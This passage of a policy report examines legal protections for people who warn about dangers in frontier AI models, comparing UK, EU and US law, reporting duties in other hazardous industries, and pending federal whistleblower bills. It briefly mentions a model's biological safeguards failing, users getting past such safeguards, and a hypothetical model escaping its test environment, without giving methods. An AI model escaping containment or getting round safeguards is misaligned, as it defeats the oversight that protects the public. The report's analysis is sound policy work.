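Her employer would probably dispute that anyone was likely to be endangered. When nobody has been endangered yet, the worker must reasonably believe that someone is "likely to be". An appeal tribunal read "likely" as requiring more than a possibility, in a case about a different part of the same section. A developer could say that an attack using its model is improbable. The worker could reply that only the danger has to be likely, not the injury. People who live below a cracked dam are in danger even if it will probably hold. Tribunals have had little occasion to apply this reasoning to AI.

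The law covers employees, agency workers and many contractors who do the work personally, but generally not people who run their own business. Protection starts on the first day of the job. An employer can't use a confidentiality agreement to prevent a protected disclosure. Compensation for dismissal has no upper limit, and a dismissed employee can ask for temporary relief while her case continues, but she must apply within seven days.

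### Whom a British worker can tell

A worker needs only a reasonable belief to tell her employer or the organisation responsible for the danger. An employee of a testing company can therefore warn the developer directly. To tell a "prescribed person", usually a regulator on an official list, a worker must also reasonably believe that her information is substantially true and that the matter falls within that regulator's remit.

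The list includes the Information Commissioner for personal data and the Financial Conduct Authority for finance, but no regulator specifically for advanced AI. The Health and Safety Executive may come closest for a biological danger, because it oversees laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens and its remit includes some risks to the public from other people's work. Its lawyers might reasonably doubt that this remit covers a crime committed by a chatbot's user. Members of Parliament are also on the list, but only for subjects that another listed body covers.

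Prescribed persons don't have the Directive's duty to follow up. Since 2017, most have had to publish yearly figures on the disclosures they receive and a summary of the action they took, but whistleblower law doesn't require them to investigate any particular disclosure.

The AI Security Institute isn't on the list, although it has some of the government's best expertise on the subject. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and was set up to do research, so it tests models by agreement with the companies. It cannot fine developers, take a model off the market or compel anyone to hand over records. In 2024 the government said it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but the institute still relies on their cooperation.

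The rules for wider disclosures could still protect a worker who warned the institute. She would need to reasonably believe that her information was substantially true, and she couldn't be acting for personal gain. Telling her employer first would normally satisfy a further condition. A tribunal would decide whether the disclosure was reasonable, taking into account who received it and how serious the danger was. It should view disclosure to a government laboratory with its own biosecurity specialists more favourably than disclosure to a newspaper, but she could not be certain of winning when she decided to speak.

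### The evaluator in Europe and Britain

The table assumes that a hosted general-purpose model with systemic risk is on sale in both the European Union and the United Kingdom, and that the biology evaluator has found that its safeguards no longer work.

| The evaluator's position | If she works in the EU | If she works in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Any employee of the developer | Protected if she reasonably suspects a breach of the AI Act | Protected if she reasonably believes that people are likely to be endangered |
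| Individual contractor | The same protection | Usually the same, unless she runs her own business |
| Employee of an outside testing company | Protected, and so is her firm | Protected against her employer, but not if the developer drops the firm |

Suppose she works in Paris and reports to a French authority on March 1. It must acknowledge her report by March 8 and give her feedback by about the start of June, or September if it can justify the delay. She could instead, or as well, use the AI Office's tool. That report would go straight to the body that can evaluate and restrict the model, but the office would not be bound by those deadlines.

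In London she wouldn't need to identify a breach, and it wouldn't matter whether she belonged to the safety team. Her managers would be free to disagree, and if they did, no British authority would have a clear duty to settle the question. She might do better to write to the AI Office as well, since the model is on sale in the EU. The Directive wouldn't protect her, but a British tribunal could find that she acted reasonably in warning the regulator with the power to act, especially after her managers had rejected her concerns.

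## How do other hazardous industries handle warnings about products in use?

In the United States, makers of reactor parts, aircraft and household products must tell a regulator about a serious defect even if it has not yet hurt anyone, and the regulator can order a remedy. State AI laws put no such duty on the biology evaluator's managers. The older rules sometimes fail, partly because the company often decides whether a danger is serious enough to report, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX.

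| Industry | Who must report, and how fast | Who must assess the warning | What the regulator can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Directors and senior officers, within two days of learning of a defect | The company, normally within 60 days, and the regulator under its own policy | Repairs or an immediate shutdown |
| Aviation | The manufacturer, within 24 hours of deciding that a defect could cause a listed danger | The manufacturer and the regulator, with no single deadline | Repairs or a ban on flying |
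| Medicines | The company, within 15 days of learning of a serious and unexpected reaction | The company, and the regulator through regular screening | New warnings, or withdrawal, usually after the chance of a hearing |
| Household products | Makers, importers and sellers, within 24 hours of having good reason to suspect a serious hazard | The company, normally within 10 working days | A recall, after a hearing |
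| Cars | The manufacturer, within five working days of deciding that a safety defect exists | The company, and the regulator if someone files a formal petition | A recall, after the company has had its say |

### Nuclear power

The nuclear industry has detailed rules for faults in parts already in use, in addition to the layers of backup that David Robinson wanted AI companies to copy. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, applies these rules to suppliers as well as plant owners.

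Under the NRC's *Part 21—Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance*, a firm that finds a part departing from its technical requirements has 60 days to decide whether the fault could create a "substantial safety hazard", meaning a major loss of protection for the public. If it needs longer, it must send the NRC an interim report saying when it will finish. If the fault could create such a hazard, the firm must tell a director or responsible officer within five working days, and that person must then notify the NRC within two days and send a written report within 30. The NRC should therefore learn of a possible serious fault within about ten weeks, even if the firm is still studying it.

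The written report to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must state where the faulty parts are, what the company is doing about them, who is responsible and how long the work will take. Suppliers keep a list of their buyers for ten years. A supplier that can't evaluate a fault must tell its customers within five working days so that the customers can evaluate it. A director who knowingly fails to notify the NRC can face a personal fine, and a wilful violation can be a crime. The newer Part 53 rules for reactors also require notice within two days, according to the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations.

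The 60 days start only when the company completes the document that first identifies the fault, so slow paperwork delays every later step.

An ordinary employee can skip all this and call the NRC, which withholds callers' identities as far as the law allows. Under the agency's allegation policy, a board of managers decides whether to inspect, open an investigation or ask the company for an answer. Staff normally write to the caller within about 30 days, and again at the end with their findings. This is close to a duty to follow up, although it comes mostly from agency policy. Federal law also protects employees of plants and of their contractors from retaliation, and the NRC can punish a company for it separately from any claim the employee brings.

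OSHA, the Labor Department's workplace safety agency, handles complaints from employees who warn about products in use. Wiley and Garza (2026), in *OSHA Whistleblower and Retaliation Protects*, count more than twenty federal statutes that it enforces, each with its own coverage, deadline and test of causation. For example, nuclear workers have 180 days to complain, while airline workers have 90. Safety News Alert's list of the industries involved includes pipelines, railways and food, but not AI.

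Part 21 would be hard to copy for AI because it defines a fault as a departure from technical requirements in a purchase contract or an approved design. A valve has a rated pressure, but nobody has set a limit on how much a chatbot may help with virology. The rule would work better for a narrower finding like the one SecureBio made before GPT-6.2 Astra's launch, when a model answered requests it was supposed to refuse. A developer could specify a refusal rate in advance, and an inspector could check it.

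The NRC doesn't always use its powers. In 2001 its staff suspected cracks in parts on top of the reactor at Davis-Besse in Ohio and drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of the year. The owner asked for more time, and the agency let the reactor run until mid-February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving a thin metal lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that concern about the owner's costs had strongly influenced the delay.

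### Aviation and the Boeing 737 MAX

Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can report mistakes and hazards confidentially to NASA, which has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish pilots. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually escapes a penalty. NASA can alert the FAA and manufacturers to a hazard, but it can't order anyone to fix it.

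When the FAA finds an unsafe condition that probably affects other aircraft of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive, and nobody may fly an affected plane without complying. In an emergency, the directive can take effect immediately. The FAA keeps a register of every American aircraft, so it knows who must comply.

All of this existed when Boeing developed the 737 MAX. The plane had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. A House committee investigation found that a Boeing engineer had asked in 2015 whether the system was vulnerable if that sensor failed, but Boeing kept the design.

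The MAX began carrying passengers in May 2017. Within months, Boeing engineers discovered that an alert meant to tell pilots when the plane's two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the aircraft. The company decided this was not a safety problem and planned to fix it in a later software update. It did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the first crash. In June 2018, a factory manager, Ed Pierson, urged his superiors to pause production because he thought exhausted workers were making mistakes. His warning was not about MCAS, and production continued.

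On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, an automated flight-control system, on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots how to respond if the problem recurred. In December, FAA analysts estimated that without a repair, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the plane three days later, after many other countries had done so.

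The duty to report did not help with the sensor alert because it depends on what the manufacturer determines, and Boeing had determined that the fault was harmless. The evaluator's managers could reach the same conclusion about her test result, perhaps sincerely, and a rule modelled on aviation's would then not require them to report it. A rule that required companies to report serious internal disagreement would avoid this problem, but it would also produce many more reports.

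After the first crash, the FAA had plenty of information and full authority to ground the 737 MAX. It chose a weaker remedy because it expected pilots to cope until the new software was ready. The agency had also delegated much of the plane's certification to Boeing's own employees, so it relied partly on the company to understand the system. An AI regulator with few specialists would probably depend on developers in the same way. In 2020, Congress tightened the FAA's supervision of company employees who do certification work and explicitly extended aviation whistleblower protection to manufacturers' staff.

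NASA can also publish thousands of anonymised reports for anyone to study, because an account of a near miss on a runway doesn't help someone cause one. Publishing AI biosecurity reports is riskier, because a record of how one user got past a model's biological safeguards might help another do the same. The NRC is a better precedent here, since it already handles allegations about plant security whose details it can't make public.

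### Medicines

Drug trials involve too few people to reveal every danger, so companies must keep monitoring a medicine's safety after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. If a company learns that a patient had a serious reaction not listed on the label, it must tell the FDA within 15 days, even if it doubts that the drug was responsible. Doctors and patients may also report reactions. Federal law requires the FDA to screen these reports regularly and publish a list of possible new risks every quarter.

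A single report doesn't have to prove anything, because statisticians look for patterns across many reports. This works even though most adverse reactions go unreported. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that the median estimate of the unreported share was 94%.

A trial in 2000 suggested that the painkiller Vioxx increased the risk of heart attacks. The FDA could ask its maker, Merck, to change the label but could not order it to, and the two didn't agree on a new label until April 2002. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004 after another trial confirmed the danger. Two months later, an FDA scientist, David Graham, told the Senate that Vioxx might have caused 88,000 to 139,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States, and that his superiors had pressed him to soften his conclusions. Because Graham worked for the regulator, better protection for Merck's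 staff would not have helped him.

In 2007, Congress gave the FDA the power to order label changes. A company now has 30 days to propose new wording or explain why it disagrees, and after a short discussion period the FDA can impose its own wording.

Withdrawing a drug against its maker's wishes can take years. In October 2020, the FDA proposed withdrawing Makena, which doctors prescribed to prevent premature birth, because a large trial had found no benefit. The company contested the proposal, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023. The government can immediately suspend a drug that poses an imminent hazard, but has done so only once, with the diabetes drug phenformin in 1977.

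An AI law could borrow the FDA's staged process for drug labels, which gives a company a fair chance to object without letting it delay for years. The FDA's reporting system is a poor fit for biological misuse because it detects harm that happens to many patients separately, and the first clear report of a pandemic might come too late. The FDA can also compare new evidence with trial results from before approval, but no one has comparable figures for how much a chatbot raises the risk of an attack.

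### Household products and cars

Under the law on household products, a company must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of having information that reasonably supports the conclusion that its product could create a substantial hazard. If it isn't sure, it can normally take up to ten working days to investigate. The duty to report depends on what the evidence supports, so a manager can't avoid it simply by refusing to draw a conclusion.

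Companies still report late. Peloton began to hear in December 2018 that its Tread+ treadmill could pull people and objects underneath it. By the time it reported the problem, it knew of more than 150 incidents, including 13 injuries and the death of a child. It initially resisted a recall and called the commission's April 2021 public warning misleading, but agreed to a recall the next month. In 2023 it paid a penalty of about $19 million, mostly for reporting late. That year, in the first criminal prosecution of individuals under this duty, a jury convicted two executives of failing to report dehumidifiers that could catch fire.

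The commission can order a recall only after a hearing, so it usually negotiates one. In the meantime, it can protect people by publicly warning them to stop using the product, as it did with the treadmill. With a chatbot, attackers could also use a public warning to learn which model to try.

Car safety law gives anyone the unusual right to petition the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to investigate a suspected defect. The agency must grant or deny the petition within 120 days, though it sometimes misses this deadline, and it must publish its reasons if it refuses. A petitioner can still expect a reasoned answer, which The Midas Project has not had from California's Attorney General.

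NHTSA can also reward insiders. Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer at Hyundai, told the agency in 2016 that the company was not properly dealing with engines that could seize or catch fire. Hyundai dismissed him. In 2020 Hyundai and its affiliate Kia agreed to penalties over late and inaccurate reports about the engines, and the next year NHTSA paid Kim more than $24 million. His case is close to the evaluator's because he warned about a danger in products customers were already using. But Hyundai had broken clear recall rules, while the evaluator's employer may not have broken any.

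Modern cars also resemble hosted models in that their makers can repair them remotely. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars by sending them new software meant to strengthen the controls on its Autopilot driving system. Four months later NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the update had worked, partly because cars that had received it were still crashing. An AI regulator would similarly need to retest a model after a repair.

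Older cars are more like open-weight models, since repairs depend on owners acting and many never do. But the manufacturer can use registration records to write to owners. The developer of an open-weight model usually has no list of who holds a copy, and some holders would refuse the repair.

### Paying people to report

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) runs the best-known American reward scheme for whistleblowers. If someone's original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC pays that person between 10% and 30% of the money it collects.

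SEC whistleblower payments vary widely from year to year. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) records over $255 million for 47 people. Its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records a little over $60 million for 48 people. Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026) reports more than $158 million and 65 awards in the year to September 2026.

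The SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in 2025, and two people sent about 12,000 of them. The law firm Orrick (2026) reports 53,753, a figure that also counts ordinary complaints and referrals. An agency required to investigate every tip fully could spend nearly half its time on two people's tips, so any duty to follow up needs a quick way to close hopeless cases. The SEC can bar people who repeatedly make frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five in 2025.

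The scheme also affects how people report. The SEC may increase an award if the person used the company's internal channel and reduce it if they waited too long to report. In 2025 it cut eight awards for unreasonable delay.

However, rewards depend on penalties. One person gave the SEC substantial help in a case that ended in 2025 but received nothing at the time, because the agency had not collected any money. The SEC (2026) brought 348 enforcement actions in the following year, 22% fewer than the year before, according to Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions*. Awards often come years after a tip, so a fall in cases could reduce payments later. The evaluator would have a worse problem, because if her finding led the company to repair its filters the next day, as she hoped, there would be no fine from which to pay her.

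The SEC's Rule 21F-17 would be easier to apply to AI. Under the rule, no person may "take any action to impede an individual" from contacting the agency about a possible violation (quoted in the National Law Review's *Still More on Whether the SEC Exceeded Its Authority*, 2024). The ban includes threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can act before such an agreement has kept anyone quiet. In 2015 the engineering company KBR settled a case over the wording of its confidentiality statement, although the SEC had not alleged that the statement had deterred anyone (Holland & Knight, *Overblown?*, 2022). KBR rewrote the statement to make clear that staff could go to the SEC.

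Some lawyers argue that the SEC had no authority to make a rule as broad as Rule 21F-17. A legislature could avoid that dispute by writing the ban into a statute, as *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) proposes for AI. In 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements with its staff broke the rule. They had to base their complaint on securities law because no similar rule covered warnings about AI safety.

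Disputes over who counts as an insider have also arisen in financial law. Gitau and colleagues cite two senators' complaint that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, many because the whistleblower worked for a subsidiary. Congress amended the act in 2010 to cover subsidiaries, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held that it also protects employees of a listed company's contractors. California's narrow definition of a covered employee could cause similar disputes.

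### Do rewards and protection change what people do?

The best study of whistleblower rewards uses the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the federal government and keep a share of what the government recovers. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) examined more than 5,000 such lawsuits from 1994 to 2012. During that period, three appeals court decisions made suing more rewarding in only some parts of the country. The study compared how these lawsuits changed in courts bound by those decisions with how they changed elsewhere.

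Whistleblowers filed 6.9% more lawsuits where rewards had increased. Government investigations lasted 36.5% longer on average, and the share of lawsuits that ended in a settlement rose by 3%. This suggests that the extra cases were not mostly worthless, since officials should have dismissed worthless cases quickly. People also did not become less likely to raise the matter inside the company before suing. An earlier version of the work, by Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019), had noted that only 30% of cases settled, which raised the concern that rewards attract many weak claims. The later comparison tests that concern better because it shows what happened when rewards went up.

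Dey and colleagues also followed the people who sued. More than a third said their employer had fired them, and only 21% reported no retaliation. Their incomes were later about 7% to 9% lower than those of similar colleagues, or up to $6,500 a year, though the researchers estimated income from the neighbourhoods where people lived. The average expected reward of about $140,000 would cover that loss for about two decades, but it is far less than the nearly $2 million in equity that the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked.

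Evidence on protecting whistleblowers comes mainly from workplace safety. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) attributes 14% of the fall in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994 to American states forbidding employers from firing workers for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation after an injury. The estimate is unusually valuable because it measures deaths and not just complaints. But protecting compensation claims also gives employers a reason to prevent accidents, so warnings may account for only part of the effect.

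Financial security also seems to affect whether workers report problems. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that workers filed more safety complaints after large increases in unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. Inspectors then found more violations, so at least some of the additional complaints were valid. The effect was concentrated in firms where retaliation was more likely.

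Employees keep quiet for reasons besides fear of losing their jobs. They often don't know that a regulator has a whistleblowing programme, or doubt that it will investigate a tip, according to Heese and Leonelli (2025) in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*. Regulators increasingly respond with press releases describing how whistleblowers helped in enforcement cases.

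### What AI law could borrow

The case for protecting insiders has the most support, since studies with different designs all found that people report more when they risk less by doing so. None of the studies involved AI, and most concerned fraud or workplace accidents, which investigators can usually confirm by examining accounts or machinery. An AI regulator would find it harder to confirm a disputed virology result, and more warnings would help only if someone could tell which ones were well founded.

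The evidence that duties to report and assess make products safer is weaker. Nuclear power, aviation and medicine adopted these duties along with licensing, inspections and approval before sale, and no one has run a comparison that separates their effects. The Davis-Besse and 737 MAX cases show that a regulator can know about a danger, have the power to stop it and still wait, but not how many accidents the same rules prevented.

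The broad usefulness of AI models also makes them harder to regulate. Removing a model's dangerous knowledge of viruses may also make it worse at vaccine research, whereas an airline can replace a faulty sensor without losing anything it wants from the plane. A regulator would therefore have to weigh benefits against risks in nearly every case, as the FDA does with drugs, but with much less data.

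A ban on impeding reports and protection for contractors and outside evaluators would be the easiest rules to copy, because neither requires measuring what a model can do. A duty to report dangerous capabilities would need an agreed test for them. Until one exists, lawmakers could start with failures that are easier to define, such as a safeguard that no longer blocks what the developer publicly said it would. They could also borrow the wording of the household products rule, under which the time limit for reporting starts when the evidence reasonably points to a hazard, regardless of what managers have concluded.

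## What would the federal proposals change for people who warn?

The main federal proposals would stop AI companies from punishing employees and contractors who warn the government about a serious danger, in most cases even if nobody has broken a law. They would not require anyone in government to assess the warning. None was law at the start of December 2026. One would also suspend some state AI laws for three years.

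### The texts and where they stand

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) in May 2025 with Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and four other senators. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Grassley said "too many people working in AI feel they're unable to speak up".

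In June 2026 Grassley and Coons tried a faster route by filing protections that Sayidali and colleagues call "nearly identical" as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress almost always passes. But filing an amendment only makes it available for a vote. The Congressional Record (2026) for June 23 shows senators filing dozens of amendments to the same bill without the Senate voting on them. Congress was still working on the bill in early December, so it was not yet clear whether the final law would protect AI whistleblowers.

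A much larger House proposal, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), deals with whistleblowers in Section 113 and would create federal safety duties and audits in other sections. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it in June as a discussion draft. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), they and four colleagues introduced a bill on the same subject on July 23, and the House referred it to two committees. The bill's one-sentence summary mentions federal oversight of frontier AI but not whistleblowers. One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take it up in September and add language on containing models, according to Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026).

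| | S. 1792 and, in substance, the defence amendment | Section 113 of the House draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Current and former employees and independent contractors | The same |
| What they may report | A breach of federal law involving AI, a failure to respond appropriately to a serious danger, or a security lapse that could let someone obtain advanced AI | A breach of federal law involving AI and, probably, a serious danger |
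| Whom they may tell | Regulators, law enforcement, the Attorney General, Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague who can investigate or act | The same |
| Burden of proof | The worker shows that her report contributed to the punishment, and the employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway | The same |
| Remedies | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, damages and legal costs | The same |
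| Arbitration | An employer cannot require it before the worker seeks relief | The same |
| Confidentiality agreements | They cannot remove her rights, but an employer may still use wording that discourages reports | The same |

Neither federal proposal sets a computing threshold for protection. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would apply to almost any business that pays someone for work. It defines AI broadly, though it excludes common products that contain AI, such as word processors. It would therefore cover staff whom SB 53 generally leaves out, such as employees of a company that makes biological design tools or a start-up that removes the safeguards from an open-weight model.

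Under both texts, a worker would complain to the Labor Department first. If the department had not decided within 180 days, she could take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury. She would have up to six years to sue, and sometimes longer, but she might have much less time to complain. Both texts borrow the complaint procedures for airline workers, who have only 90 days, and a court might apply that deadline to her.

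### Reporting a danger that breaks no law

The main change is that an insider could report a "substantial and specific danger" without identifying a law that her employer had broken. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an employee who foresaw that an OpenAI model might escape from its test environment. Under current law, it is unclear whether she could safely have told the government.

The phrase comes from the law that protects federal employees, so courts have had decades to interpret it. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a police chief had said publicly that she had too few officers to keep parks and roads safe. A federal appeals court held that judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be. Unlike SB 53, this test doesn't require showing that more than 50 people might be hurt. But the court said that a danger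 doesn't qualify if it could cause harm only under speculative or improbable conditions.

That limit would matter greatly in a case about biological misuse. The biology evaluator could easily show that a pandemic would be severe enough, but her employer would reply that she can't name anyone who intends to cause one or say when that person might act. As under SB 53, her best response would be to cite her test records and the developer's own risk assessment.

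Robert MacLean's case offers some support for an AI evaluator who warns of misuse. In 2003 MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter that his agency was taking marshals off overnight flights, soon after it had warned them of a possible hijacking plot. The agency later dismissed him. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the agency's secrecy regulations did not remove his whistleblower protection. Like the misuse of a released model, the danger he described depended on unknown attackers exploiting a weak defence. However, the court ruled on secrecy, not on whether the danger was specific enough, and MacLean could point to a recent warning about a plot, which an AI evaluator will seldom be able to do.

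### "Failure to appropriately respond"

S. 1792 adds a condition to the federal employees' standard by protecting reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. Gitau and colleagues, writing for the think tank CARMA and the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders, want Congress to remove that condition. They argue that an insider would have to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the response, and that no one knows what counts as "appropriate". An employer could also defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic.

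Workers would face a double burden, but it is lighter than this suggests because the bill also protects reports of conduct that a worker reasonably believes to be such a failure. She could be wrong about the danger, the response or both and still be protected, as long as she had good reasons for each belief.

Timing is a more serious problem, because the first person to raise a danger, if she raises it inside the company, would have the weakest claim to protection. Suppose the evaluator discovers the broken safeguards on Monday, tells her manager on Tuesday and loses her job on Wednesday. The company's lawyers could argue that on Tuesday the company had not yet failed to report the danger, because it had only just heard of it. She could answer that selling the model without adequate safeguards was already a failure, and a court might agree.

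Waiting would help her only somewhat. Suppose the company opens an inquiry and blocks the exact wording she used in her test. Six weeks later she tells a senator that similar requests still work, and the company fires her. Its lawyers would call the inquiry and the new filter an appropriate response. A case about why she lost her job would then become a dispute between experts about how well the filter worked.

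The extra words have some purpose. AI models carry many known dangers, and Congress may not have wanted to protect reports about dangers that a company is handling well. The words also give managers a reason to investigate and keep records. But deleting them would be better, because an unnecessary report to an official does the company little harm, whereas a worker who misjudges what a court will call appropriate could lose her career.

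The House draft omits those words but is ambiguous in another way. It defines an AI violation as a breach of federal law, but also protects any "lawful disclosure" under the federal employees' statute, which covers dangers as well as breaches. The natural reading is that private workers could make the same kinds of report, since the reference would otherwise do little for them, but an employer could argue that the statute protects only disclosures by civil servants. If a worker won that argument, the House draft would protect her warning more simply than S. 1792, because her company's response wouldn't matter.

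### Proposed amendments

In July 2026, Gitau and colleagues also proposed additions to S. 1792. Most address real weaknesses, but several would create new problems.

The bill protects an evaluator at an outside testing company from her own employer, but not from the developer whose model she tests. Testing organisations often work with developers under unpaid partnerships, so it is harder to close this gap by treating their staff as contractors. Evaluators may see a developer publish only its favourable results, or design a test that is likely to understate what a model can do. Gitau and colleagues would protect any person or organisation that a developer gives access, under a written agreement, to a non-public system or related safety information. They compare this with a law that protects employees of federal contractors.

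Developers control most outside evaluators' access, and they might invite fewer evaluators if ending a partnership could lead to a lawsuit. The proposed wording is also so broad that it could cover a business customer trying an early version of a model, or a testing firm that complains because it expects to lose a contract. Congress could limit the protection to people engaged to test or audit a model. A law requiring outside testing would address the loss of access more directly.

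S. 1792 covers breaches of federal law but not state law, so an employee who reported that her company had violated SB 53 would have no federal protection unless she could also point to a serious danger. Gitau and colleagues would add state laws on AI and let workers report to state officials. They acknowledge that this would complicate matters by making federal judges interpret new and disputed state rules. Contractors would gain the most, because California already protects employees who report such breaches.

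The bill provides double back pay but does not specify whether that includes shares, and courts have disagreed about similar questions. Engineers at Anthropic report median total pay of about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in equity. A hypothetical employee earns $300,000 in cash and $300,000 in shares each year, and wins her case two years after her dismissal. If the shares have tripled in value, she has lost $600,000 in cash and $1.8 million in equity. Doubling only the cash would give her $1.2 million, half of her $2.4 million loss.

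Gitau and colleagues would double the equity too, for a total of $4.8 million, twice her loss. An award that large could tempt someone to turn an ordinary employment dispute into a safety complaint. A court would also have to guess when she would have sold shares whose price moves quickly. Paying for lost equity once and doubling only the cash would avoid much of the windfall.

A dismissed worker on an H-1B visa might have to leave the country after 60 days, about four months before S. 1792 would let her take her case to court. Gitau and colleagues propose treating the withdrawal of a visa petition as retaliation if her report prompted it. Once she had made a credible case, they would also have the government let her stay and work for up to two years, renewable while her complaint continued.

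Because a whistleblower would get this help before winning her case, some people facing ordinary layoffs might file weak complaints to stay in the country. The law could exclude many of them by requiring documents that show the worker reported the danger before the company decided to dismiss her. The proposal would still draw an AI bill into the much harder politics of immigration.

Gitau and colleagues propose a rule, taken from California's SB 497, under which a court would presume retaliation if an employer punished someone within 90 days of a report, unless the employer showed otherwise. An employee who expected a bad performance review could file a report first to gain this advantage, and an employer could avoid the presumption by waiting until day 91. The presumption would probably change few outcomes, because the bill already requires a worker to show only that her report was a contributing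 factor, and a dismissal soon afterwards is good evidence of that. It might still reassure someone deciding whether to speak.

Retaliation could cost a company up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation. For a developer with $30 billion in revenue, that is a maximum of $300 million, compared with the $10,000 that California's Labor Commissioner can impose. Managers who deliberately retaliated could go to prison for up to a year, or up to five years if the worker had reported a substantial and specific danger. Penalties this large would get directors' attention, but they might also make managers afraid to discipline anyone who had ever raised a safety concern, including someone who had leaked trade secrets. The revenue-based fine seems easier to defend than the prison terms because an agency could set it well below the maximum in a doubtful case.

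A worker could go public if official channels had produced no adequate action within a reasonable time, if the danger was imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believed reporting would be futile or lead to retaliation or a cover-up. Gitau and colleagues call protection for direct public disclosures unprecedented in the United States. That may be broadly true for private employees, but MacLean, a federal employee, took his warning to a reporter, and the Supreme Court sided with him.

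The proposal excludes classified information, but the prompts that get a model to help with a weapon may not be classified. An honest employee might also be mistaken, and a public claim is harder to correct than a confidential one. A safer rule would protect her for saying publicly that a safeguard failed and officials did not act, but not for publishing the method.

Trade secret law could put people who warn at legal risk even when they report confidentially. S. 1792 protects only a "lawful act", and the existing federal protection for people who give trade secrets to officials covers only reports of suspected lawbreaking. A developer might argue that an evaluator acted unlawfully if she handed over test records about a danger that broke no law. Congress could prevent this by extending the trade secret protection to every report that the bill protects.

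### Federal pre-emption

Section 121 of the House draft would pre-empt, or override, some state laws by barring states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The ban would last three years unless Congress renewed it. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the ban covers the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that labour groups and AI safety advocates criticised it. S. 1792 contains no such ban, so it would add to state protections without replacing them.

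Supporters of the House draft argue that AI development is nationally important and needs uniform rules. This argument is stronger for technical duties than for whistleblower protections. A company might struggle to write three different safety frameworks, but it can follow the strictest state's retaliation rule everywhere by not retaliating against people who warn.

The draft would not override state laws that are not specific to AI, so general employment laws such as New York's section 740 and Illinois's Whistleblower Act would continue to protect people who report dangers. SB 53's protection for safety employees is at greater risk. California could argue that the law regulates how companies treat their staff, not how they develop models, but a developer could respond that it applies only to companies that train very large models and exists to control the risks of training them.

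Warnings about released models would be more likely to keep their protection under state law. The draft preserves state laws on activities that occur "upon or after" a model's deployment, and defines development as work done before then. An evaluator who reported a problem two months after launch could argue that California's law still protected her, while a colleague who found the same problem a week before launch might have lost that protection. Neither could be sure until a court ruled.

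Pre-emption could also leave employees with fewer breaches to report. It appears to take effect as soon as the act becomes law, but large developers would have up to a year to publish their federal safety frameworks. For much of that year, a company that ignored its published framework might not be breaking any enforceable rule. The federal framework and audit duties would expire after three years, along with pre-emption, but the draft's whistleblower section has no expiry date. If Congress let those duties lapse and the states did not quickly revive their own, workers would still have the right to report breaches but fewer rules to cite.

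### The hypothetical evaluator

The table shows how the proposals would apply to the biology evaluator in California, assuming that her employer or client is a frontier developer and ignoring any effect of pre-emption.

| The evaluator's position | Today | Under S. 1792 | Under the House draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety employee of the developer | Protected by SB 53 | Protected if she reasonably believes the company has not responded appropriately | Probably protected |
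| Another employee of the developer | Protected only if she suspects a breach of the law | The same as a safety employee | Probably protected |
| Individual contractor | Not normally protected | The same as a safety employee | Probably protected |
| Employee of an outside testing company | Not protected against the developer | Not protected against the developer | Not protected against the developer |

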